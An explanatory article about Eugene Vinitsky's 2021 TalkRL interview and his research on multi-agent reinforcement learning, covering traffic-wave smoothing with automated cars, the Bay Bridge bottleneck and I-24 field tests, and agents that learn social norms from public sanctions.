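# Eugene Vinitsky on the TalkRL podcast: traffic control, social norms and multi-agent reinforcement learning

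## The 2021 interview and the ideas it assumes

Eugene Vinitsky is an engineer who works on reinforcement learning (RL), which means training a system by trial and error to choose actions that raise its total reward over time. He applies it mostly to cars and traffic, where many drivers act at once and each one's best move depends on what the others do. In August 2021, while a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, he gave an interview to TalkRL, a podcast about RL research hosted by Robin Ranjit Singh Chauhan, a software engineer. According to the episode notes, they discussed social norms and sanctions, traffic simulation, and mixed-autonomy traffic (in which some cars are automated and people drive the rest).

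The interview is episode 27, dated 18 August 2021, and runs for 66 minutes, according to the listing for TalkRL's *Eugene Vinitsky* (2021). No readable transcript turned up. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "talkrl-podcast"* describes 39 machine-made transcripts of the show but does not list the episodes. This account therefore relies on the episode notes, the papers they cite, and what Vinitsky has written or said elsewhere.

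### Vinitsky and the four papers

Vinitsky came to RL from physics, which he studied at Caltech and UC Santa Barbara before starting a doctorate in controls engineering at Berkeley, according to the transport research centre C2SMART's profile *Eugene Vinitsky*. "I was coming from a weird background," he told Nathan Lambert, a friend from Berkeley, in the 2025 Interconnects podcast *Interviewing Eugene Vinitsky on self-play for self-driving and what else people do*. His doctoral adviser was Alexandre Bayen. TWIML AI's *The Future of Mixed-Autonomy Traffic with Alexandre Bayen* (2019) introduces Bayen as the director of Berkeley's transportation institute, with a background in control theory (the mathematics of steering physical systems) and an interest in what self-driving vehicles could do for overall traffic flow.

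As a student at Berkeley, Vinitsky was one of the main developers of Flow, a software library for training and comparing controllers for automated cars. He also interned with Tesla's Autopilot team and with the multi-agent team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and spent time at Facebook AI Research. His profiles give different dates for his time at Apple. His page on an NYU site, *Eugene Vinitsky*, places it during his doctorate, while C2SMART says he joined Apple's Special Projects Group as a research scientist afterwards. Both could be true. He is now an assistant professor of civil and urban engineering at New York University and still trains simulated drivers. In 2026 Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, with Vinitsky as the last-named author, released open-source software for this training in *Announcing OpenGigaflow*.

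His stated research goal is to see complex, human-like behaviour emerge when groups of learning agents interact. The four papers in the episode notes come at this from different sides:

- *Lagrangian Control through Deep-RL* (2018), with Kanaad Parvate, Aboudy Kreidieh, Cathy Wu and Bayen. Can automated cars relieve a bottleneck from inside the stream of traffic? "Lagrangian" is a term from fluid mechanics for following individual particles as they move, as opposed to watching the flow from a fixed point. A traffic light acts from a fixed point; an automated car moves with the flow.
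- *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL*, with Nathan Lichtle, Parvate and Bayen. Can the cars still improve the flow when each one acts for itself and nobody directs them from the centre?
- *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (the full title adds that the settings are decentralized), with Raphael Köster, Joel Leibo and three others. Can an agent learn what a group disapproves of by watching whom the group punishes?
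- *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, with Chao Yu, Akash Velu and others. How well does a standard algorithm do when several agents have to work as a team? PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is a widely used RL algorithm that limits how far each update can move what the agent has learned.

All four take for granted some ideas that a newcomer won't have, and the easiest way into them is a single car.

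### One learner

In a simple example, a car in dense motorway traffic observes its own speed, the gap to the car in front, and that car's speed, then picks an acceleration. A second later, it receives a reward of one point for every metre it has covered, minus a penalty if it had to brake hard, and the loop repeats. The rule that turns the observation into the action is called the policy, and is now usually a neural network. Training runs this loop a very large number of times and adjusts the network so that actions that led to a better total reward than expected become more likely.

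The word "total" matters here. Suppose the car can close the gap in front, which earns 22 points this second, but the car ahead then brakes and the next second brings only 5. Hanging back earns 18 points and then 16. A car that grabbed the larger immediate reward would finish with 27 points when it could have had 34. RL algorithms therefore work with a sum over time, usually of the form

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

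where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) a number between zero and one that sets how much the future counts. With γ at 0.9, hanging back wins by 32.4 to 26.5. With γ at 0.2 the car is so short-sighted that closing the gap wins, by 23 to 21.2. Vinitsky's own definition in Interconnects leans on the same point: an agent acts, sees the state of the world, sometimes gets a reward, and tries to optimize its cumulative behaviour over long stretches. He called this both the hard part and the exciting part.

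Someone also has to specify the reward, which is difficult for driving because, as Vinitsky told Lambert, there is no abstract notion of good driving to copy into the program. The simulated drivers he helped to build at Apple earned their main reward by reaching a series of goals without colliding. A car that crashed received a penalty and never reached its goal. The team added small rewards for keeping to the lane and facing the right way, partly because a car can't learn by trial and error conventions that people invented, such as the meaning of a stop sign.

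### Several learners

When the other cars learn as well, the setting becomes multi-agent RL, in which several agents learn or act in one environment. This creates at least three problems that do not arise when only one car learns.

When other drivers are learning too, the environment our car faces keeps changing. Suppose our car is learning to merge, and gains 10 points if the driver in the next lane gives way but loses 50 if that driver doesn't. Waiting earns nothing. If the other driver yields with probability p, pushing in earns 10p − 50(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above five sixths. Early in training the other driver yields 95 percent of the time, so pushing in earns 7 points on average and our car learns to do it. But the other driver is also learning, and later yields only 70 percent of the time, so pushing in now loses 8 points on average. What our car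 learned was correct at the time, but its stored experience no longer matches how the other driver behaves.

It is also hard to tell which car deserves credit. Suppose ten automated cars all receive the same reward, based on how well traffic moves overall, and each car's choices change that reward by an independent random amount of the same typical size. Then nine tenths of the variance in any one car's reward comes from the other nine cars. A car's reward may fall after a good decision because a car half a mile back made a bad one. This noise averages out with enough data, but the amount needed grows with the number of cars. One could estimate how the group would have done if one car had acted differently, which requires either a simulator that can replay the scene or a good learned estimate. Or one could reward each car for its own speed, which makes the signal much cleaner but creates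 a different problem, covered in the discussion of social dilemmas below.

The most fundamental change when moving from one agent to several is in what counts as a good policy. A single agent is doing well if its reward is high, but with several agents, Vinitsky said in Interconnects, the question becomes "reward with respect to whom". He gave the example of a poker bot, which can only be evaluated by playing another poker bot, so the result depends on the opponent. By his account, much of the field consists of coming up with different definitions of a good policy.

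Some games have a satisfying definition of optimal play. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as Go, a best way to play exists even if nobody ever finds it, and an agent that played that way could not be beaten. Such play forms a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Driving also has equilibria, but too many to define a single best way to drive. Keeping right is best if everyone else does, and the same is true of keeping left, so a car trained only among drivers who keep right would do well in Boston but fail in London. Vinitsky worries about a subtler version of this problem. Cars that only practise with copies of themselves might invent a code in which some pattern of left and right blinks means "I am turning left at 25 miles an hour". Human drivers would not understand the code, even though it worked well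 among the copies.

### Why not put one controller in charge?

An obvious response is to replace the several learners with one central computer that sees the whole road and drives every automated car. This makes the problem single-agent again.

Central control is difficult partly because there are so many joint actions. If each car chooses among five accelerations, ten cars have 5¹⁰ joint choices, or about 9.8 million. Asked in 2025 about using RL with large sets of actions, Vinitsky said that around 500 seemed fine and that at 5 million "all bets are off". Joint choices can be broken into pieces, so the count somewhat overstates the difficulty. A central controller also needs a fast and reliable link to every car. In mixed-autonomy traffic, it would still not control the human drivers, who adapt to what the automated cars do.

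Two of the four titles therefore include the word "decentralized". Decentralized agents act, and sometimes learn, from their own information without a central controller. They don't have to differ from each other. In the Apple project, every simulated car ran a copy of the same network, but each copy received information only about its car's surroundings, and Vinitsky counts that as decentralized.

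### When selfish driving hurts everyone

Rewarding each car for its own speed, as suggested above, gives it clear feedback on its performance. It can also produce a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does.

In an invented example, ten drivers approach a bottleneck, and each can either leave room for others to merge or push forward. Pushing forward saves the driver one minute, but the braking it sets off delays all ten drivers, including the one who pushed, by 0.3 minutes each. Pushing therefore saves a driver 0.7 minutes overall, whatever the other nine do, so all ten push. Each driver saves one minute but loses three, and arrives two minutes later than if everyone had left room.

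More generally, write b for what the selfish act brings the agent, c for the harm it does to each member of the group, and N for the size of the group. There is a dilemma whenever

c < b < Nc.

If b is smaller than c, acting selfishly leaves even the person who does it worse off. If b is larger than Nc, the act does more good than harm overall.

The same arithmetic applies to ten fishing boats on one lake, where an extra tonne of fish is worth 1 to the boat that lands it but depletes the stock enough to reduce every boat's later returns by 0.3. The difference is that the loss is delayed. A low γ makes overfishing worse, because the agent gives little weight to later losses, but it isn't the cause. Even with γ at one, so that the future counts in full, each boat weighs a gain of 1 against a loss to itself of 0.3 and takes the fish. A single owner of all ten boats would leave the fish in the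 water, because the owner would bear the whole loss of 3.

Not every traffic jam is a social dilemma. Sometimes there are more cars than the road can carry. Stop-and-go waves, the bands of braking and accelerating that travel backwards through dense traffic, can arise because people react late and then overreact, which benefits nobody. Better control would help with these waves even if every driver were selfless.

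One remedy for a real dilemma is to penalize selfish behavior. In the bottleneck example, any sanction (a punishment or other mark of disapproval that one agent directs at another) worth more than 0.7 minutes leaves a driver worse off for pushing forward. Another remedy is to change the goals of some agents. Suppose a designer controls four of the ten cars and includes everybody's delay in their reward. Each of the four then leaves room, because pushing forward would gain it 1 minute but cause 3 minutes of delay in total. The six human drivers still push forward and arrive 0.8 minutes late instead of two, while the four automated cars arrive 1.8 minutes late. Everyone is better off, but the people in the automated cars gain the least.

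## Using a few automated cars to improve traffic

A stop-and-go wave can start when one driver brakes, even without a crash, roadworks or a merge. Each driver behind reacts late and has to brake slightly harder than the one in front. In light traffic the gaps between cars absorb the disturbance, but above a critical density it grows from car to car until someone stops. Cars then leave the front of the jam while others join the back, so the jam moves backwards along the road.

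One car can interrupt this by driving at the average speed of the traffic ahead instead of speeding up and slowing down with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car in front alternates between 20 seconds at 10 metres a second and 20 seconds at 2, for an average of 6. A follower that holds a steady 6 covers the same distance in the same time, and the driver behind it doesn't have to brake. The follower needs room, though, because the car in front gets 80 metres further ahead in each fast spell before the gap closes again.

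### A ring of 22 cars

Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues had already shown that about 20 people driving round a circle produce such waves unprompted. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) describes a repeat of the experiment with an automated car in the ring. The team put 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane circle 260 metres round, so each car had about 12 metres of road, including its own length. They told drivers to behave as in rush hour and to catch up if a gap opened, so that nobody would smooth the traffic on purpose. Once a wave had lasted at least 45 seconds, the team switched one car to steadier driving.

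They tried three versions. In the first, a program held a chosen speed unless the gap ahead became too short. In the second, a trained person did the same with the pedals. In the third, a program worked out the average speed from the car's own recent speeds. Each time, the wave formed and then died down once that one car changed its driving. Fuel use fell by up to 40 percent, and throughput (the number of cars passing a point in a given time) rose by up to 15 percent.

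None of this needed RL, and the second version hardly needed automation. The ring was also a favorable place to test the idea, because nobody could change lanes into the gap and the traffic that the car smoothed circled back in front of it.

### Flow and the Bay Bridge

On roads with merges and several lanes, a good driving rule is harder to work out by hand. Flow, a software library that Vinitsky helped develop, lets researchers search for one with RL. It connects a traffic simulator, usually SUMO, to standard RL software. The simulator moves every vehicle forward by a small time step, then the policy picks each automated car's acceleration, sometimes using only the car's own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Researchers can base the reward on whatever they want from the road as a whole, such as a higher average speed or lower fuel use. In their paper *Flow*, Wu,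 Kreidieh and colleagues (2017) found that automating 5 to 10 percent of the cars raised the average speed of all traffic by at least 40 percent in the settings they tried.

Formulas control the human-driven cars in these simulations. SUMO's default formula makes each car go as fast as it can while keeping enough distance to stop safely if the car ahead brakes as hard as possible.

Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL*, used Flow to study a bottleneck instead of a wave. Their road is a scaled-down version of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, with four lanes merging into two and then one, where the real bridge goes from 15 lanes to 8 to 5. With only human drivers, traffic flowed freely as long as fewer than about 2,300 cars an hour arrived. Above 2,500, a queue almost always formed,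 and the queue itself reduced the number of cars getting through to about 1,550 an hour, an effect called a capacity drop.

An invented example shows why the drop does so much damage. A merge passes 40 cars a minute when traffic flows freely but only 30 once a queue has formed. Normally 36 cars arrive each minute, which the merge can handle. Then 44 arrive each minute for five minutes. A queue forms, the merge drops to 30, and 70 cars are waiting when the burst ends. Arrivals return to 36 a minute, but the merge still passes only 30, so the queue grows by 6 cars a minute and reaches 430 an hour later. If something upstream had held back 4 cars a minute during the burst, the merge would have kept passing 40. Only 20 cars would have been waiting when the burst ended, and all of them would have got through in the next five minutes.

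Many motorways hold traffic back this way with traffic lights on entry ramps, known as ramp meters. Vinitsky presents the method in the 2018 paper *Lagrangian Control through Deep-RL* as an alternative, because ramp meters are expensive to maintain. Automating 10 percent of the cars was enough to improve the outflow from the small model of the bridge. A set of test problems from the same year also included the bridge, with one computer controlling all the automated cars. Vinitsky (2019) reported in *Autonomous vehicles for social good* that the cars learned to regulate how fast traffic entered the last merge, and that throughput rose by 35 percent with one car in ten automated. He said that how to decentralize the system without losing performance was an open question.

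The 2020 paper takes up that question. Each automated car now controls only its own acceleration, and only on the stretch just before the bottleneck, where it can stop and choose when to go. All the cars run copies of one network and share one reward, the number of vehicles that have just left the road. Vinitsky and colleagues varied what a car could observe. The "radar" setting gives it the speeds and distances of the nearest vehicles ahead and behind in each lane. The "aggregate" setting adds roadside data on the number of vehicles in the bottleneck and average speeds along the road. The "minimal" setting gives it little more than data on the vehicle in front and the count in the bottleneck. The table gives the outflow when 3,500 cars an hour arrive, and compares the result for the best-informed cars with the outflow of 1,550 an hour without automated control.

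| Share of cars automated | Minimal (cars per hour) | Radar and aggregate (cars per hour) | Gain of radar and aggregate over 1,550 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,803 | 1,817 | 17% |
| 10% | 1,829 | 1,888 | 22% |
| 20% | 1,811 | 1,980 | 28% |
| 40% | 1,878 | 2,034 | 31% |

Vinitsky and colleagues give slightly different percentages. Their abstract gives 20 percent at the lowest share of automated cars and 33 percent at the highest, while the body of the paper gives 15 percent at the lowest. They trained 35 copies of each policy from different random starts and kept the best. At a 40 percent share, many of the training runs were unstable. The automated cars in the table rely on roadside sensors to count the cars in the bottleneck. With radar alone, at a 10 percent share, the outflow was about 100 cars an hour lower but still far above the uncontrolled level, so a fully decentralized version works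 in simulation.

The team compared the policies with two baselines. One was a conventional traffic-light controller, which lets more cars in when the bottleneck holds fewer than a target number and fewer when it holds more. The other applied the same rule to automated cars. The learned policies beat the second baseline at every share of automated cars. Automated cars control the flow less precisely than a traffic light because each one that goes takes a string of human drivers with it, on average 19 when 5 percent of cars are automated. The traffic light did much better, and the learned policies matched it only when 40 percent of cars were automated. The main advantage of using the cars is therefore that nobody has to install and maintain the lights.

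Training also exposed an incentive for cars to wait. A car stops collecting reward when it leaves the road, so the car that goes first gets nothing for the traffic it has helped. In the paper's two-car illustration, both cars get 1 if both go and cause congestion. If only one goes, it gets 0 and the one that waits gets 2. Waiting is never worse for either car, but if both wait, both get 0. The shared reward was supposed to rule out this kind of social dilemma. The team fixed the problem by sending departing cars back to the start of the road during training, so that they kept collecting reward. They switched this off for testing.

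### From simulation to Interstate 24

Before going onto a real road, the researchers simulated a stretch of Interstate 210 in Los Angeles. Automating 10 percent of the simulated cars cut average fuel use by 25 percent, according to *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024). But the team had created the traffic waves artificially by imposing a low speed limit at the far end, and Vinitsky called them "very unrealistic" in his dissertation, *From sim-to-real* (2022).

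So they built a simpler simulator around real data. A car with sensors recorded its own speed and the traffic ahead of it on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. In the simulator, the first car replays one of these recordings, an automated car follows, and a line of simulated human drivers comes behind, all in one lane. The drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for acceleration:

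acceleration = a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²], where s\* = s₀ + max(0, vT + vΔv / 2√(ab))

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ the speed on an empty road, s the gap ahead and s\* the gap the driver wants. Δv is how fast the driver is closing on the car in front, and the other letters are fixed settings, such as reaction to distance and comfortable braking. With the team's settings, a driver at a steady 10 metres a second keeps a gap of about 14 metres. If the car in front suddenly slows by 2 metres a second, the desired gap grows to about 21 metres and the driver brakes at 1.4 metres per second squared. The team chose settings that make a line of such drivers amplify waves, and added random noise to start them.

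Researchers first tested the resulting policy on the road with four cars in I-24 congestion. The cars behaved as they had in the simulator. Jang and colleagues report an energy saving of about 11 percent for this stage, based on simulation rather than the road test.

The reward went through five versions before the larger test. The first penalized the automated car for its own fuel use and for hard acceleration, and the simulated cars crashed, since a crash put an end to the penalties. With the second, some policies saved fuel for the automated car but none for the traffic as a whole. The third also counted the fuel of the 24 drivers behind and looked further into the future. Simulated miles per gallon then rose by 20 percent for the traffic and 27 percent for the automated car itself. The final version was

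r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v\*)² − c₃E − c₄I

where a is the car's acceleration, v its speed, v\* a target speed from a central server, and E the average fuel use of the car and those behind it. I is 1 when the gap ahead is too small or too large, and otherwise 0. The c's are weights. Without a penalty on large gaps, the cheapest solution in fuel is to stop.

In November 2022 the team ran 100 Nissan Rogues on I-24 during the morning rush hour. The policy adjusted the speed and gap settings of each car's own cruise control, which kept its usual safety functions. It was less decentralized than the bridge controller, because a server sent every car target speeds based on traffic data about three minutes old. It was also trained as a single-agent policy, using PPO on one automated car at a time, so the road test did not use the bridge paper's multi-agent training. A second policy took over above 60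 miles an hour, because in simulation the first had slowed free-flowing traffic by more than a quarter.

Friday was the only day of the week when the full fleet ran without reported problems. On Monday most of the cars ran ordinary cruise control for comparison, and on Tuesday bad weather kept the main fleet off the road. The server went down for about ten minutes on Wednesday and responded slowly or not at all on Thursday.

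A network of 276 cameras tracked all the traffic on 4.2 miles of the road, recording about 600,000 trajectories each morning. Traffic varied too much from day to day for a direct comparison with mornings without the automated cars, so Jang and colleagues sorted vehicles by how far they were behind the nearest automated car. Speeds varied less close behind an automated car, and vehicles there burned less fuel. On Friday, in the slower traffic, their measure of the spread of speeds and accelerations was 10.2 for vehicles within 300 metres and 14.4 for those 300 to 600 metres back.

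They rightly call these findings preliminary. Vehicles close behind an automated car were also going more slowly on average, and because the fuel figure is for each instant, a slower vehicle can score better without using less fuel per mile. Stretches of road far from any automated car may also have differed in other ways. In a simulation of one congested scenario with 4 percent of the cars automated, miles per gallon rose by 9 percent, a figure the road data neither confirm nor refute.

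The clearest evidence of a wave dying out comes from one Toyota RAV4 in the same experiment. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) describes the car's hand-designed controller, which used no RL. At each moment it calculates three accelerations: one that keeps the car safe, one that moves it towards a target speed and one that anticipates the car in front. It then applies the lowest. On the Wednesday, the RAV4 met a wave in the third of four lanes. The variance of speed was 19.6 among the vehicles ahead of it and 9.4 among those up to 400 metres behind, which is 52 percent lower. The typical deviation from the average speed was 4.4 metres a second ahead of the car and 3.1 behind it. The same wave carried on in a lane without an automated car. The effect faded after about 600 metres, and the variance over the full 1,400 metres behind the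 car was about the same as ahead of it.

The 52 percent comes from one car and one wave, so it may not be typical. Both papers came out in final form in 2025, according to the publication list of CSL@Vanderbilt, a research group at Vanderbilt University. Together they are fairly good evidence that an automated car can calm the traffic just behind it, but a fuel saving for the whole highway remains unproven.

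### Cut-ins, simulated people and who pays

A driver who holds back leaves a gap, and other drivers may move into it. In the main bridge simulations, cars could not change lanes. When Vinitsky and colleagues allowed lane changes, outflow fell sharply at low shares of automated cars, because human drivers moved into whichever lane was moving. They argue that painted lines forbidding lane changes would be cheap, and that SUMO exaggerates the problem by letting cars switch lanes instantly. On the highway the gaps were smaller, since the longest setting on the Rogues' cruise control is about two seconds. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) found fuel savings of over 15 percent on recordings with many waves, with 4 percent of cars automated, and the controller still worked when they added lane changes.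 The road measurements already include the effects of any real drivers cutting in. However, a car cutting in closely could switch off the RAV4's controller, and the driver then had to open a new gap by hand.

The objection that simulated drivers aren't real ones is harder to answer. *Highway Congestion Reduction through Reinforcement Learning Based Eulerian Headway Control* (2024) describes a simulated merge on I-24 where the lane-changing settings alone determine what kind of jam forms. Aggressive drivers cause congestion that never clears, and timid ones leave most of the road unused. A researcher who picks the wrong setting may train a policy to solve a problem that the real road doesn't have. Replaying recorded traffic makes the waves that reach the automated car more realistic, but the drivers behind it are still simulated with formulas tuned to amplify waves. If real drivers amplify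 them less, the simulated savings are too high. The I-24 cameras now provide better data, and *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) draws on them for more than 500,000 trajectories through real waves.

Holding back to improve traffic can put an automated car's own driver at a disadvantage. Vinitsky noted that completely blocking one lane at a bottleneck improves the outflow a good deal, but it punishes the drivers in that lane and would lead to road rage. Smoothing a wave should be less of a burden, since a car at the average speed arrives at the same time, and in the simulations the automated car saved more fuel than the traffic around it. The slower speeds near the automated cars on I-24 suggest that smoothing can still delay the car, and a buyer who notices may turn the feature off. Speed-limit signs avoid this problem because they apply to every driver.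 *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes using multi-agent RL to set the limits on 67 overhead sign gantries along 17 miles of I-24. But signs are more expensive than using cars already in the traffic, and drivers still have to obey them.

Smoother roads may also attract more traffic. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that automated vehicles could cut American fuel consumption by up to 40 percent or raise it by up to 100 percent, depending partly on this induced demand. Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) quotes Benjamin Seibold, a mathematician on the highway project, who promised only a steadier and cleaner drive: "These vehicles will not eliminate congestion". In the simulated wave scenario, the deployed controller raised throughput by less than 3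 percent, which partly answers the concern because it leaves little room for extra cars. The bridge controllers raise throughput by up to a third, so induced demand is a much greater concern for them. The bridge simulations fix the number of arriving cars in advance, and a week on I-24 is too short for people to change how they travel, so neither could have detected the effect.

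## Learning social norms from public sanctions

Four players can each pay 1 into a pot. The pot doubles, and all four split it equally whether or not they paid. Each payment of 1 therefore returns 0.5 to every player. If all four pay, each finishes 1 ahead. But whatever the others do, each player does 0.5 better by not paying, so selfish players all keep their money and gain nothing. This makes the game a social dilemma. Fining players more than 0.5 for not paying solves it, just as a large enough penalty does for the drivers at the bottleneck.

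Somebody has to impose the fine, though, and if that takes effort, each player would rather leave it to the others. The players also have to agree on what to fine. Suppose there are two pots, red and green, where money in one cancels money in the other and only the difference is doubled. If all four players pay into red, everyone still ends up 1 ahead. If two pay into each pot, everyone ends up 1 behind, which is worse than if nobody had paid. Fines won't help if half the players fine payments into green and the other half fine payments into red.

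In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) studied whether learning agents could overcome both problems by watching whom the others punish. They define a social norm as a shared pattern of punishing, so a group has a norm against littering if its members tend to punish litterers.

The agents don't share their rewards or policies. Most earlier methods that reliably produced cooperation in such games let agents see or redistribute each other's rewards. Competing car companies may not want to publish their cars' rewards, and human drivers couldn't publish theirs. But any driver can honk, and other drivers can hear it. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that cars could log such events in a shared database and use it to adapt to the driving customs of different cities.

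### How the agent learns a norm

In the paper's games, agents punish, or "zap", each other with a short-range beam. Whenever one agent has another in range, every agent receives a record of what the first one saw and whether it fired. Holding fire counts as approval. A single image of the scene is enough because agents change color to show what they last did. The authors compare this to scolding a child with chocolate all over its face when you didn't see it take the cookie.

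Each agent uses these records to train its own classifier, a neural network that takes in a scene c and outputs Ψ(c), the estimated probability that the group would punish. The training penalty for each record is

−log Ψ(c) if the agent fired, and −log(1 − Ψ(c)) if it did not.

An output of 0.8 therefore incurs a penalty of 0.22 if a zap followed and 1.61 if it didn't. According to the paper's appendix, training averages the penalty over punished and unpunished scenes separately, so the two groups count equally even if punishment is rare. An output above 0.5 thus means that agents punish such scenes more often than average, not necessarily that most agents would punish them. If agents zap grey neighbours 3 percent of the time and red ones 1 percent, a well-trained classifier labels grey as disapproved.

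The classifier then changes what the agent gains from punishing. On top of its reward from the game, it receives

An agent receives a reward of +α if it zaps another agent in a scene the classifier labels as disapproved, −β if it zaps in any other scene, and 0 if it doesn't zap.

In one game α is 0.2 and β is 0.4, and a berry is worth 1 or 2 points. The reward α gives agents a reason to impose the fine, while the penalty β discourages indiscriminate punishment. If half its targets were disapproved of, an agent that fired at random would lose an average of 0.1 points per shot.

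A3C, a standard RL algorithm, trains each agent's separate policy network to maximize the combined reward. The policy receives the view around the agent and the classifier's label. An agent gets no direct reward for obeying a norm, but it learns to comply to avoid being zapped. The first zap freezes it for 25 time steps, and another within 50 steps deducts 10 points and removes it from the game for 25 steps.

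In this system, a small initial agreement about whom to punish can grow. In the example of the grey and red agents, the difference between 3 and 1 percent may be chance, left over from early training, when agents act almost at random. But every agent now earns 0.2 for zapping grey and loses 0.4 for zapping red, so the rates might move to 8 percent and half a percent. The next batch of records then shows a clearer difference, the classifier's label becomes more reliable, and agents learn that turning red protects them. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. It helps the group settle on one way of cooperating, whether or not that way is any good.

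Continued training can also undo what the classifier has learned. Once everyone complies, there are no new examples of the offence, and the network may forget how to recognize it. Agents may also give up free-riding faster than they give up stray zapping, so that most recorded zaps hit cooperative agents and the classifier learns to recommend punishing them. The team therefore stopped the classifier's training after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. This would be a problem for cars meant to pick up local customs, because a car with a frozen classifier that moved to another city would go on enforcing the old city's norms.

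### Berries and pollution

The team tested the agents in two games. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share a field with 384 places where berries grow. The berries are red, green or blue, and each color grows faster the more of the field it covers. Agents can replant berries in another color, but this takes time they could spend eating. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other. The other half prefer green in the same way. By the paper's growth formula, a field of one color can produce about 0.37 berries per time step, compared with 0.12 for an even mix, so the agents can eat more if enough of them help replant the field in one color.

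The other game, Clean Up with Startup Problem, resembles the two pots. Apples are worth 1 point each. There are two kinds of pollution, and apples grow faster the more one outweighs the other. If the agents clean both equally, no apples grow. The paper does not give the group size for this game.

The baseline in both games was a group of A3C agents without the classifier and its added reward. In 20 runs of Allelopathic Harvest, groups with the classifier earned more total reward than the baseline, and their most common color covered more than half the field on average. In 10 runs of Clean Up, groups with the classifier favored one kind of pollution and earned more than the baseline. The totals include the points agents lost through punishment but exclude the added reward for punishing, so that reward does not account for the higher totals. The paper shows these rewards only as graphs.

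Agents with the classifier directed more of their punishment at agents that departed from the group's usual behavior. The number of zaps stayed about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and rose in Clean Up.

Results varied widely between runs. Some groups in Allelopathic Harvest settled on blue, and one fell back into complete free-riding late in training. When agents could learn only from sanctions they experienced themselves, they still beat the baseline but did worse than with the public record. Setting α and β both to 0.9, just below the value of an apple, also reduced the group's reward slightly. An agent could then gain from a zap its classifier disapproved of if the zap won it an apple.

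The experiments support the claim that a public record of punishment can help agents coordinate, at least in games where everyone's recent behavior is visible. The team had to adjust how the game showed that behavior. At first, agents that ate berries turned grey even when there was little left to replant, which made them look like free-riders. They learned to recolor berries needlessly to avoid punishment, so the team let agents stay colored for longer once one color dominated the field. Drivers don't look any different after cutting someone up, and Vinitsky and colleagues say that other norms might need a classifier that watches video instead of a single frame.

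### When the norm is useless or harmful

The groups that settled on blue show that a norm can catch on even when everyone would prefer a different one. Still, blue was better than no agreement. If agents ate everything that grew, a blue field would yield about 0.37 points a step for the whole group, while an even mix would yield at most 0.20, even if every agent got its favorite color whenever possible. A red or green field would yield about 0.55 if the agents shared the berries equally. These figures don't account for planting and punishing, but they suggest that the game was an easy test, because agreement on any color made the field more productive. If blue berries had been poisonous, the same bandwagon effect could have led the group to punish anyone who planted something else.

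Vinitsky and colleagues accept much of this objection. They write that in some games their agents might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms, and that they can't fully explain how the agents select one. They add that enforcing a norm takes effort, which may not be worth it. They consider the arbitrariness an advantage for modelling human societies, since people keep plenty of bad norms too. That is reasonable for social science, but it doesn't help engineers who have to deploy the agents in traffic.

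A related DeepMind study, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), partly defends useless norms. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trained populations of 12 agents, eight of which played at a time, to forage for berries worth 4 points each. One kind of berry was poisonous and, 100 steps after being eaten, reduced the value of later berries to 1 point. In some populations, eating it also marked the agent in a color that only others could see. An agent that zapped a marked agent gained 15 points, and its target lost 35. An agent that zapped an unmarked one lost 20.

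Without any rule, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, because the delay made it too hard to tell which berry had caused the harm. When eating it led to a mark, punishment followed sooner and they did learn. A third set of populations had the same rule plus a "silly rule" that also marked anyone who ate one particular harmless berry. For part of training, these populations earned the most, even though each punishment lowered a population's total by 20 points, the value of five berries.

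Köster and colleagues' explanation is that agents have to become good at catching and punishing offenders before anyone has much reason to comply. The silly rule gives them more offenders to practise on, and the skill carries over to the important rule. The team also put single agents in an empty room with one berry or one marked player. Agents trained with the silly rule avoided the poison more and punished the marked player faster than those trained with only the important rule.

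The advantage was temporary. The team divided training into ten periods, and the silly-rule groups earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth, though the difference in the sixth was no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests. The experimenters also fixed the rules in advance and gave large rewards for enforcement, so the study cannot show which rules a group would adopt on its own. Every population with a silly rule also had an important one. The result suggests that harmless norms are less wasteful when a group also has useful norms to enforce, but it gives no reason to expect harmful norms to disappear.

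### Sanctions among language models

Language models have already learned many human norms from text, so testing whether they can learn a new one requires a norm they couldn't have seen before. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 invented, arbitrary rules, such as queueing in a zigzag or leaving by a particular door. A model controls a newcomer among the customers of a simulated café or shop. Anyone who breaks the hidden rule gets a red X that everybody can see. After 200 steps, the newcomer has to follow the rule in new situations without further feedback.

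The best of seven language models finished its task without a violation in 55.3 percent of tests. Models sometimes changed their behavior after being sanctioned themselves but learned little from sanctions on others, and extra training barely improved this. In the 2021 paper, by contrast, agents did better when they had access to everyone's sanctions. The comparison is a little unfair to the language models, since the 2021 classifiers trained for tens of millions of steps.

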